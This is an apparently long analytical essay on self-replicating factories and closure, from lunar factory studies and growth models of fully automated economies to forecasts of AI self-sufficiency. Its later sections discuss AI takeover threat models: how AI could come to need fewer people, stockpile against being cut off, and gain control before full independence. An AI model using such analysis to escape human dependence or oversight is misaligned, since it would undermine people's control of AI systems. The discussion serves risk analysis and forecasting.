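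Other assumptions affect the result. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass landed rises from 41 to 83 tons, unless the industry takes several more years. The main cases assume each printer produces 0.5 kg an hour, while commercial printers of the time produced 0.10–0.15 kg. At the commercial rate, a generation could need ten years to build the next. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to copy them as well. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts, much as the NASA team had planned.

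Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, summarises the results as 12 tons landed to build 150 tons of industry, or 42 tons landed to build up to 100,000 tons. Metzger gives the reduction in launch mass for the second case as better than 20,000 to 1, but 100,000 divided by 42 is only about 2,400. The 100,000 figure is probably a mistake, since it is the number of robots in the original model. That model has 41 tons landed and 40,000 tons of industry, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1.

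Metzger also writes that the 100-ton factory of the 1980 study had only 80% closure, so 20 tons of each copy would come from Earth. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, which does not match the study's own claims. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* argues for "virtually 100%" closure in materials processing. Closure in parts could well have been lower, but the NASA team could not calculate it without a parts inventory. At 80% closure, the 511 copies made in the team's first ten working years of simple doubling would have required about 10,000 tons from Earth.

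### The Tukey Ratio

The NASA team's Tukey Ratio is the imported share of all inputs by mass. If the only inputs are the materials that end up in the machines, the ratio equals 1 − c, and one ton of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tons of machines.

In Freitas and Gilbreath's chapter on the orbiting factory, the ratio is one of ten criteria for choosing manufacturing processes, and it counts against mechanical milling, for example. The chapter defines it as the fraction of materials that can come from space, but also as the inverse of the "mass multiplication ratio". These definitions conflict, because at 96% closure the multiplication ratio is 25 and its inverse is 4%, which is the fraction from Earth.

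The result also depends on what counts as an input. A factory with 96% closure that processes 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of local material has a ratio of 4% if the soil it throws away does not count. If all the soil counts, the ratio drops to about 0.1%, although the factory imports the same amount. Under the second method, a factory could improve its score by digging up more soil than it needs.

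Imports that the factory uses up also count, even though they do not end up in the finished machines. The orbiting factory would get soil from the Moon on spacecraft that burn lunar oxygen with hydrogen from Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that each kilogram of hydrogen lifted from Earth delivers 4.8 kg of soil, or up to 8.1 kg if the Moon base combines the hydrogen with lunar silicon to make a different fuel. If the factory has 96% closure and turns all the soil into machinery, then at the lower figure each ton of machinery needs 40 kg of imported parts and about 200 kg of hydrogen. One ton of imports therefore supports 4.2 tons of machinery, compared with 25 tons when only the parts are counted.

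### Why mass is a poor measure of dependence

Calculations by mass treat all imports as interchangeable. In practice, each imported part sets its own limit, and the scarcest one determines how much the factory can build:

number of copies = the smallest value of (stock of part i) / (amount of part i per copy)

Suppose each 100-ton copy needs 3,990 kg of imported bearings, lubricants and instruments and 10 kg of imported chips. This is 96% closure by mass, and 40 tons of imports in these proportions is enough for ten copies. If a 40-ton shipment includes only 20 kg of chips, it is enough for only two.

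One shortage can also lead to others. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (2014) describes a bacterial cell as a self-replicating factory in which each kind of processing unit is needed to make at least one other kind, a property called essentiality. If one kind runs out, production of another stops, which may stop others in turn.

In the third generation of Metzger's model, the industry makes 90% of its electronics by mass while importing every chip. Other measures of closure can give very different results for the same machine. Each humanoid robot in the model has a mass of 150 kg, of which 15 kg is electronics. Suppose it contains 400 kinds of part, 100 of them electronic, and that electronics cost $1,000 per kilogram and everything else $20. If the industry imports only the electronics, its closure for the robot is:

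| Measure | Local share |
|---|---|
| Mass | 90% |
| Kinds of part | 75% |
| Value | 15% |

The imported share by mass predicts the freight, so studies of lunar factories rely on it. The share by kinds of part better indicates how much design work remains, although it counts a chip and a screw equally. The share by value matters more on Earth, where transport is cheap and a factory has to pay for its imports. A kilogram of imported electronics supports 10 kg of robots, but a dollar's worth supports only $1.18 worth.

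*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) looks instead at the complexity of the parts a replicator receives. A module with a microprocessor takes a great deal of work to make before assembly begins, especially if one includes building the chip factory. By this standard, robots that assemble such modules have a low degree of self-replication, while organisms have a high one. This measure captures the dependence on chips better than mass does, but it is harder to quantify because the result depends on whether one counts features, manufacturing effort or the factory.

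A supplier count shows how many outside companies a factory depends on, but not how hard they are to replace. A factory with 6,000 suppliers, like Ford's Rouge, may be able to replace most of them, while a chip plant that needs EUV machines can buy them only from ASML. The count also leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers.

None of these measures shows how long a factory could run if it were cut off from imports. That time can be estimated by dividing the stock of each vital item by the rate at which the factory uses it, and taking the shortest result. A factory with enough bearings for eight years, chips for three years and lubricant for four months would start to fail after four months, even if lubricant made up less than a thousandth of the factory's mass.

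## Whole economies as self-replicating factories

Industry as a whole has evidently made all its own machines, though no single plant has. According to Freitas and Merkle, Friedman treated this as an existence proof of closure, arguing that all the factories in the United States together can make both useful products and more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Freitas and Merkle also take American manufacturing as proof that full closure in materials and energy is possible.

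Some critics objected that such an economy includes people, and would soon cease to exist if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine eliminated ageing, an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. They add that human control makes no difference under their definition of self-replication.

Neither reply removes the need for workers. Even if machinists never aged, a fixed number of them could not staff an ever-growing number of factories. Each time the number of factories doubled, the staff per factory would halve, so growth would stop unless each factory could manage with fewer people. The second reply only settles what to call the system. Friedman's argument therefore proves closure for machines and workers together. Friedman claimed no more than that, since the argument was about factories that people operate.

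It is also hard to say how much of the work the machines do. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* points out that the cost of capital equipment, traced back through its supply chain, consists of the costs of labour, energy and natural resources, and that skilled labour is often a major or even dominant part. An industry without workers would have to replace this labour at every stage, including the design of the machines that made the machines.

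### The closed unit may be the world

A less convenient answer to Friedman's question is that some of the machines in American factories came from abroad. Baldwin et al. (2023) found in *Hidden Exposure* that the United States gets more than 80% of its industrial inputs from domestic sources, but relies on foreign suppliers, especially in China, much more than conventional trade data suggest. For example, a motor from an American supplier looks like a domestic purchase even if its magnets are Chinese.

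If the domestic share were 80% for machinery too, each dollar of imports would support five dollars' worth of machines. But buying more American steel wouldn't replace imports that have no domestic substitute, such as the Dutch EUV machines that American chipmakers use.

The world economy has no outside suppliers, so its machines and workers together must have closure. This proves that closure is possible at the scale of the whole world's industry, but not that a smaller system, such as one country or a 100-ton seed, could achieve it alone.

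### Input-output tables

Economists can use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast such a system could grow. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles the results into tables.

Dividing each of an industry's purchases by its total output gives a kind of recipe for its product. If carmakers buy $8 billion of steel to make $100 billion of cars, the recipe calls for 8 cents of steel per dollar of cars. The recipe for steel includes electricity, and the recipe for electricity includes steel. Adding up all these rounds of inputs gives the total amount of each good that a dollar of cars requires. As long as industries use up less than they produce, the rounds shrink and the sum is finite.

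These recipes cover goods that an industry uses up during the year. A steel mill also needs a rolling mill that lasts for decades, so a growth calculation needs further tables showing what equipment and buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann, who showed how a machine could copy itself, also modelled how fast an economy can grow. His model, which appeared in English in 1945, describes an economy as a list of processes. Each process takes in certain goods at the start of a period and leaves certain goods at the end. Machines count as both inputs and outputs because a process only partly wears them out. The problem is to choose how intensively to run each process so that all goods grow together as fast as possible.

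Let a_ij be the amount of good i that process j takes in, b_ij the amount it leaves, and y_j the scale of the process. The model looks for the largest growth factor α for which every good i satisfies

Σ b_ij y_j ≥ α × Σ a_ij y_j

where the sums run over all processes. A factor of 1.5 means growth of 50% per period.

Take an economy with only two goods, machinery and energy. In a year, each ton of machinery can do one of two jobs:

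| Process | Takes in | Leaves after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Making machinery | 1 ton of machinery, 1 unit of energy | 1.8 tons of machinery (0.9 old, 0.9 new) |
| Generating energy | 1 ton of machinery | 0.9 tons of machinery, 3 units of energy |

Suppose the economy has 150 tons of machinery and enough stored energy for the first year. The next table shows what happens when the machinery is divided between the two jobs in different ways. The energy factor is the energy generated divided by the energy used.

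| Tons making machinery | Tons generating energy | Growth factor for machinery | Growth factor for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 80 | 70 | 1.38 | 2.63 |

The first split makes the most machinery, but it uses 120 units of energy and generates only 90, so the economy can't repeat it the following year. The third generates more energy than the economy has machines to use. With a split of 100 and 50 tons, the economy ends the year with 225 tons of machinery and 150 units of energy, 1.5 times as much of each as it started with, so it can grow by 50% every year without changing the proportions.

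Now suppose that each ton of new machinery also needs a kilogram of chips, and that no process makes chips. The left side of the inequality for chips is then zero, so α must be zero as long as the economy makes any machinery. With a stock of 1,000 kg of chips, the economy could make 90 tons of new machinery in the first year and about 304 in the fourth, but it would run out of chips during the fifth. Its machinery would then shrink by 10% a year, even though chips made up only a thousandth of the machinery's mass.

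A statistician could easily hide this problem by combining chips and machinery in one sector. Chip purchases would then appear as the combined sector buying a little of its own product. The sector makes far more than it buys, so the model would again give growth of nearly 50%.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's model to American industry. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and an industrial explosion is the rapid growth that would follow if machines could make more machines without human labour. Binder used the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which track 402 industries. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every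 year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Binder from the same year, gives the technical details. The calculation covers 398 sectors, to which Binder adds one for robots and one for data centres. It looks for the highest growth rate g that satisfies

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x lists the output of every sector. The three terms on the right are the goods used up in production, the replacements for worn-out capital, and the additions to capital. No output goes to consumers or exports.

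A single-sector economy shows why the answer is so high. The equation then becomes g = (1 − a) / k − d, where a is the share of output that production uses up, k is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that a is 0.5, k is 0.7 and d is 0.1. If the economy reinvests everything, it grows at 61% a year. If people consume four fifths of what remains after production has used up its inputs, it grows at only about 4% with the same machines. Binder similarly attributes the slow growth of actual economies to consumption, which takes about four fifths of their output because extra factories would have no workers to staff them.

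Binder supposes that robots and chips replace the workers. A $30,000 robot body that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. For the workers' thinking, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one eight-chip server could replace more than a hundred workers. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

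The table gives doubling times calculated from Binder's growth rates, with each row adding a constraint. The second column of figures assumes that every plant runs day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and the third assumes no stops.

| Constraints included | Current hours (years) | Day and night (years) | No stops (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery only, free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
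| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to almost 20%, and metal production from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

### How robust the result is

*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests several of the assumptions, starting from the day-and-night case that includes the cost of robots and chips. In that case, the economy grows at 0.79 a year.

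- **Robots and chips.** If both cost ten times as much, the rate drops to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder's article says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates the effect.
- **Metals.** If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, the rate would fall only to 0.77, because mining them is such a small part of the economy.
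- **Oil and gas.** The same increase for oil and gas would lower the rate to 0.41. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil.
- **Electrification.** With projected costs for 2030, the rate is 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the energy, and 0.45 for solar panels with four hours of battery storage. When a commenter objected that four hours is not nearly enough, Binder agreed.
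- **Construction delays.** If buildings take an average of two years to become productive after the economy commits the materials, the rate falls to 0.49.

Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Binder considers the estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology. A later part of the series looks at how much faster the economy could grow if it dropped equipment that exists only for human workers, or used the cheapest production method from any American table since 1947.

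Von Neumann's model also assumes that every process works equally well at any size. Binder writes that the growth rate applies whether the automated economy develops out of an existing one or starts from scratch. This is true in the equation, since dividing every sector by a million leaves g unchanged. But a millionth of the American economy would include only a small fraction of a lithography machine, and a fraction of a machine can't make chips. The calculation therefore gives the growth rate of an economy that already has closure, but not the minimum size of such an economy.

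### Getting there from today's economy

The United States doesn't have the mix of industries that would grow fastest, and changing the mix takes time. In a second model by Binder, with 71 sectors, a planner decides each year which industries to expand. Consumption cannot fall below today's level, and no sector can produce more than its equipment allows.

The model uses energy supply as its main measure of growth, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital. With plants running day and night, supply doubles in 2.4 years if new equipment works immediately, and in about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling takes about two more years. Machinery and metals grow much faster because today's economy produces little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. The number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years.

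Binder also tried a simpler model that resembles the lunar seed. A separate automated sector reinvests everything it makes and receives a fixed share of the country's income every year. With a share of 13%, about what the United States invests in physical capital, total output doubles in roughly five years. At 0.1%, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than outside investment. This assumes that the sector has full closure, so that imported parts never limit its growth.

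### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure a year earlier with a much shorter analysis. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, estimates in two ways how long robots and other machines would take to double in number if AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. Both methods give about a year.

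1. **The productivity of factories.** In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it took about two years to produce the value of its own capital. Davidson and Hadshar expect the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human labour. They also think very capable AI could make the equipment two to four times as productive. This brings the estimate to about a year or less.
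2. **The earnings of a robot.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so it could pay for its own $100,000 cost in five months. However, doubling the number of robots also means building new factories for them, and building quickly is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years, then halve it on the assumption that AI eliminates the cost of human thinking.

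The note mistakenly gives the manufacturing figures in billions instead of trillions, but this does not affect their ratio. A summary table inverts both formulas, although the calculations are correct. The conclusion is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

The first method leaves out the capital of the mines and power plants that supply manufacturing, because a factory's value added excludes the steel and electricity it buys. It also leaves out wear. Both omissions make the estimated doubling time too short, while ignoring compounding makes it too long. Capital that produces 48% of its own value each year would double in 1.4 years if new capital started work at once, or in 1.8 years if a tenth of all capital also wore out annually. Binder's tables handle all of this better because they include the suppliers.

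The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the observation that industrial equipment produces its own value in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar also thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need raw materials, whose prices would soar, and that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to production. The authors replied that their calculation implicitly includes resource costs, since some of the capital would go into mining. If a mine took three years to build and the number of robots doubled every year, the robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This is a fair answer to the claim that mines would keep the doubling time from falling below three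 years. But the economy would have to start each mine long before it needed the ore, and Binder's figures for construction delays show that committing capital in advance slows growth.

### What both estimates assume

Neither calculation shows that full automation is possible. Binder acknowledges this, writing that to predict slow growth is to predict that full automation will not happen, and that this "may be right". Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The main calculation assumes that people do no tasks, though Binder argues that they could continue to do one in 20 without preventing a large expansion.

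Binder takes materials, parts and energy closure from the existing economy, as Friedman did, and replaces the workers with a robot that nobody has built yet. The robot's recipe is a weighted average of the recipes for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment. The model assumes information closure, since its robots and servers can do everything the workers did, including repairs and tasks that relied on knowledge the workers never wrote down.

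The tables are also less detailed than 398 sectors suggests. Binder's data on equipment and buildings distinguish only about 60 types, so a lithography machine can fall into the same class as a machine for bottling drinks. When growth requires more of this class, the calculation is valid only if the industries that make it can supply the right machines in the right proportions. With free labour and current hours, the growth rate is 0.61 with 398 sectors and 0.57 with 71, so using broader sectors does not raise it. But this comparison can't reveal a missing input that both versions group with other goods.

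Chips are the most likely example. One commenter expected doubling advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, and that a larger industry could make up for long delivery times, but added that the question needed more investigation because a chip bottleneck could be "hidden within a larger sector".

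The second half of this reply is more convincing than the first. If chips are a small share of capital, expanding their production takes little investment, provided the economy can make everything they require. The small share doesn't help if the economy lacks one of those things, as the 1,000 kg of chips in the two-good example showed. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that AI probably wouldn't speed up the construction of advanced chip plants much over a decade. But it considers AI that does only office work, at ten times human speed, whereas Binder assumes that robots do the physical work too.

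Imports cause a similar problem. The growth calculation treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that American industry could make everything the country now imports, using the recipes for similar American goods. This is plausible for ball bearings, which American companies already make, but much less so for EUV machines, which no American company has a recipe for. The transition model keeps trade at its present level and requires all additional production to come from domestic capacity, so the same difficulty arises as soon as the chip industry needs to expand.

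A model that treats imports explicitly would have to list every good with no domestic producer. For each one, it could either add the process and equipment to make it or limit growth to what foreign suppliers can ship. A table for the whole world would avoid the problem, since the world has no imports. But the international tables Binder used for comparison have only 45 sectors, which makes it even harder to see whether one machine is missing.

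## What closure implies for AI that would do without people

Binder's growth model replaces every worker with robots and servers, on the assumption that they can do the work. People who debate self-sufficient AI disagree about whether and when machines could do this. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would be a factory with full closure in materials, parts, energy and information, and its main product would be more AI.

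### The definition and a weaker milestone

The post comes from Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and distinguishes staying alive from growing. To stay alive, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. The population would then increase without any new machines, so this growth would not be evidence of closure. Once they had exhausted these efficiency gains, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

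Cotra's definition is also stricter than the NASA team's test, which required only that a factory be able to make all of its own machines. A population that grows indefinitely has to find new energy sources and raw materials as the old ones run out, and survive pollution from its own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

Self-sufficiency depends on AI's abilities and on how much work people let it do. If people still built and maintained all the power stations themselves, a capable AI population might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

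A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes a weaker milestone, adequacy, which an industry reaches when machines could produce any output at all without people. Cotra argues that no major industry has reached it yet. Farmers have far better machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but if nobody could do any farm work, the harvest would fall by 100%. At adequacy, the loss might be 99%. Two stronger milestones are parity, when an industry would lose more output by removing its AI than by removing its people, and supremacy, when removing the people would increase output.

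Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, and AI production to reach it later. AI production covers chips, chip plants, the makers of their equipment, power stations and everything else that AI runs on.

Adequacy in AI production would not be enough for self-sufficiency, because machines wear out. Suppose the industry's machines last ten years and can make their own mass in two years when people help. Without people, output falls to a fraction x of its former level, and the stock of machinery grows at 0.5x − 0.1 per year. An industry that still produces 5% of its former output is adequate, but it shrinks by 7.5% a year. To grow, it has to produce more than 20%.

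### Two forecasts

In June 2026, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for full self-sufficiency. Cotra considered it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. These are personal judgements, and Lee said it was hard to put a number on it.

Part of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee doubts that the hands of today's humanoid robots come close to human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control than by their bodies, and Binder lends this view some support with examples of skilled people using crude hardware. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid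 fingers and no sense of touch. These cases show that a clever controller can make up for a poor hand, but they offer little evidence about how long a robot hand would last, which is Lee's other concern.

Cotra and Lee agree that robot production would be fairly predictable once it started to double regularly, but they disagree about whether it has started. Cotra puts current production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. If companies made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have made about 10 million in total after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. This fits Lee's estimate that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years.

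Production could also rise faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that companies could plausibly make 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. If output then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million between 2032 and 2034. Manufacturing capacity therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, but demand would reach that scale only if the robots were already useful.

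Reliability matters at least as much as numbers. The elbow motor in Lee's robot lasts a week. If other robots can replace it in eight hours, repairs take up only about 5% of the robots' time, but 10 million such robots would need 520 million motors a year, more than five for every motor vehicle the world produces. If the motor lasted five years, they would need only 2 million a year.

### How many people AI would still need

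AI might come to need only a few people before it can do without them entirely. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and a few thousand people, directed by AI, could sustain an AI population of reasonable size. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the exact number.

His reason is that the remaining tasks would be scattered. Workers climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and that person can't also cover a refinery in another country.

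In the chip supply chain, putting one person on a single shift at each of ASML's roughly 5,000 suppliers would take about 5,000 people, before counting anyone at the mines, power lines and chip plants. Covering a post around the clock takes about five people, so 5,000 people could fill only about 1,000 such posts.

But AI would not need the whole economy. Binder points out that a self-replicating industry has no use for babysitters or lawyers. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, it could also do without much of what industry now buys for its workers, such as meals, office space and vehicles with driver's cabs. Some of the scattered tasks would disappear with these purchases. It is unclear how many would remain, since Cotra and Lee knew of no detailed map of what people still do in AI production.

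Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people. If the number is 20 million, getting down to 5,000 means eliminating all but one in every 4,000 jobs. Lee's argument about scattered tasks makes this look very hard within ten years, unless the industry also becomes much simpler or more concentrated.

The number of people AI depends on matters even if it never reaches zero. AI that depended on millions of people would need the cooperation of a large part of society. If it depended on a few hundred, Cotra warns, it might need only a small group of willing or coerced people. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while people still did essential physical work for them. A lack of closure would make it self-defeating for AI to kill everyone but would not prevent it from gaining control.

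### What Earth offers

Self-sufficiency would be easier on Earth in several ways than the lunar studies suggest. Earth's ores and scrap are far richer than lunar soil, and Earth already has a complete industry, so AI would not have to grow one from a 100-ton seed. As long as people cooperate, they can also do whatever the machines can't.

Existing machines would also provide spare parts. Suppose people disappeared and left behind 10 million AI processors, and a tenth of those in use failed each year. If the AI systems ran all of them, about 1.2 million would still work after twenty years. If they ran only 1 million and kept the rest as spares, the spares would last 90 years, as long as stored chips didn't deteriorate. A small AI population could therefore have several decades to learn to make chips.

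The AI would need electricity throughout. Without operators and fuel deliveries, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels could keep working for decades, but robots would have to disconnect some of them from the failed grid and wire them to batteries and computers. The AI would therefore need capable robots already in the right places when the people disappeared.

Earth's existing factories are an advantage, but engineers designed them for workers with hands, whereas a lunar factory would suit robots from the start. Earth's factories are also scattered across continents instead of standing on one site. Because human labour is cheap, Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand the whole system. Output would then grow quickly, but the industry would still depend on people.

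### The part the lunar studies could import

In another respect, the lunar studies make the problem look easier than it is. They could treat chips as a light import because the chips only controlled the machines that made the factory's products.

AI systems run on chips, so a larger AI population needs more of them. An industry that made everything except bare chips could reach more than 99.9% closure by mass. But once it had used up its stock of chips and better software could no longer fit more AI onto each one, its AI population could not grow. AI therefore has to solve chipmaking early, while the lunar studies could postpone it.

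Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, applies the lunar pattern to AI. He expects a machine industry in space to get its bulk material locally and import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts from Earth. Its dependence would shrink over several decades to a century as it learned to make more of these. Potapov argues that an AI relying on these imports would have good reason to cooperate at first, because a conflict would cut off its supplies when it needed them most. If the imports include chips, the dependence could last until nearly the end of that period, however much steel and glass the industry made.

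### The case for abrupt independence

AI might remain dependent on people for a long time and then become independent quite suddenly. One reason is that production often fails if a single step is missing. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model work as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The O-ring model of production is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies together the quality of every task, so if any one task has a quality of zero, output is zero. Gans and Goldfarb find that a business may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds a similar effect when AI takes over neighbouring steps in a sequence, since the gains depend on how the steps are arranged as well as on how many AI can do. Both papers are about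 businesses that still employ people, so they apply only by analogy to AI that would do without them.

Smooth progress could produce a sudden change. Suppose, for example, that AI production involves 1,000 essential tasks, and that each has the same independent chance of being something machines can do without people.

| Chance for each task | Chance that machines can do all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
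| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

At 99%, about ten tasks would still need people, but the industry would look almost fully automated. Real tasks are not independent, because one advance in robotics could automate many of them at once, which would make the final change even more abrupt.

Until then, whoever controls a missing input can block production by withholding it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several parts of chip production that can't replace one another, including ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's plants and the high-bandwidth memory that a few Korean and American companies make. An AI population that had copied TSMC's plants would still need ASML's machines and the memory. A supplier's power to block production is greatest when it is the only one, because if a hundred companies sell the missing input, all of them have to refuse.

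Cotra's measure of adequacy, the loss from removing people, also changes abruptly. It has stayed at 100% through centuries of mechanisation and would stay there until machines could do the last essential task.

### The case for gradual independence

A missing input rarely stops production completely, because producers can often use a worse substitute. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reports that motors and transformers wound with aluminium instead of copper are only about 1.3 times as large and heavy. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. An industry that relied on many such substitutes, including older chips, would be slow and wasteful, but it might still work.

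The need for people would also decline in stages. In the first stage Forethought describes, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots gradually take over until people do only the tasks where they have a strong advantage. Information closure would come first, at least for routine decisions, while closure in physical repair might take much longer. Energy and materials closure could each come at other times.

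The power to cut off supplies tends to weaken when people use it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that an export ban hurts buyers at once because they can't quickly approve another supplier or process, but over time encourages them to stockpile, look for substitutes and develop their own production. AI systems that expected people to cut them off could do the same.

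The two cases are compatible, because they describe different things. The number of inputs that require people can fall gradually, while the ability to survive without any people is closer to a yes-or-no matter. Stocks blur the boundary. AI doesn't need full closure on the day people disappear if it can fill each gap before the relevant stock runs out:

stock of input i / yearly use of input i > years needed to replace input i

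Suppose an AI-run industry can make everything it needs except a lubricant. It has a four-month stock and would need six months to learn to make more, so it fails once outside supplies stop. A delivery that doubles the stock to eight months would let it survive without any change to its machines. Independence can therefore come before full closure, and outsiders may not notice. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do some of the work and nobody knows how hard they would be to replace.

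### One task in twenty

Binder argues that production could still grow rapidly if there were a few tasks machines couldn't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

The arithmetic is right if all tasks take the same amount of work and production needs them in fixed proportions. If a share s of tasks needs people and a share w of today's workers is available, output can reach w / s times its present level. The table uses Binder's figure of one task in 20 for s.

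| Workers available (w) | Maximum output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 times |
| 50% | 10 times |
| 5% | the same |
| 1% | one fifth |
| None | zero |

Binder's figure belongs to the top row, where everyone cooperates. Even there, the freed workers have to be able to do the remaining task. If that task is repairing lithography machines at night, a former lorry driver will need a lot of training or very good instructions from AI. The workers may also live in the wrong places, as with Lee's mine in Chile. Binder's argument remains plausible under these conditions, because high wages would draw people to the work and AI could guide them.

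Fixed proportions are a strict assumption. The economists Jones and Tonetti use a model in which more of one task can partly make up for less of another, though every task remains essential. A simple version is

Y = 1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

where Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i and sᵢ is its weight. If machines supply 19 of 20 equal tasks without limit and all workers move to the last, Y can rise 400-fold instead of 20-fold. But if the amount of the last task is zero, Y is zero too, however much machines do of everything else.

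Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect automation to speed up growth only slowly. In their simulation, output is 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds. Their result is consistent with Binder's arithmetic because they model gradual automation, whereas Binder starts with 19 of 20 tasks already automated.

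For AI without people, only the bottom row of the table applies. The industry can then run on its stocks for a while, but the twentyfold growth doesn't by itself make them last longer. An industry 20 times as large may have 20 times the stock, but it also uses it 20 times as fast. Growth could provide more robots and laboratories to work on the missing task before people leave.

If people refuse to work, the outcome lies between the top and bottom rows. A general strike is hard to organise, and output would remain at its present level if 5% of today's workers stayed. But the few people who know how to do an essential task could stop production by refusing, even if everyone else wanted to continue. Binder's reply therefore rebuts the claim that a few unautomated tasks would keep growth slow, but it doesn't show that AI could do without people.

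### A route around present industry

All this assumes that AI would depend on factories like today's. Cotra thinks AI might instead develop a different technology before robots could take over the existing one. Very intelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biological research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run on machines resembling bacteria, which would replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

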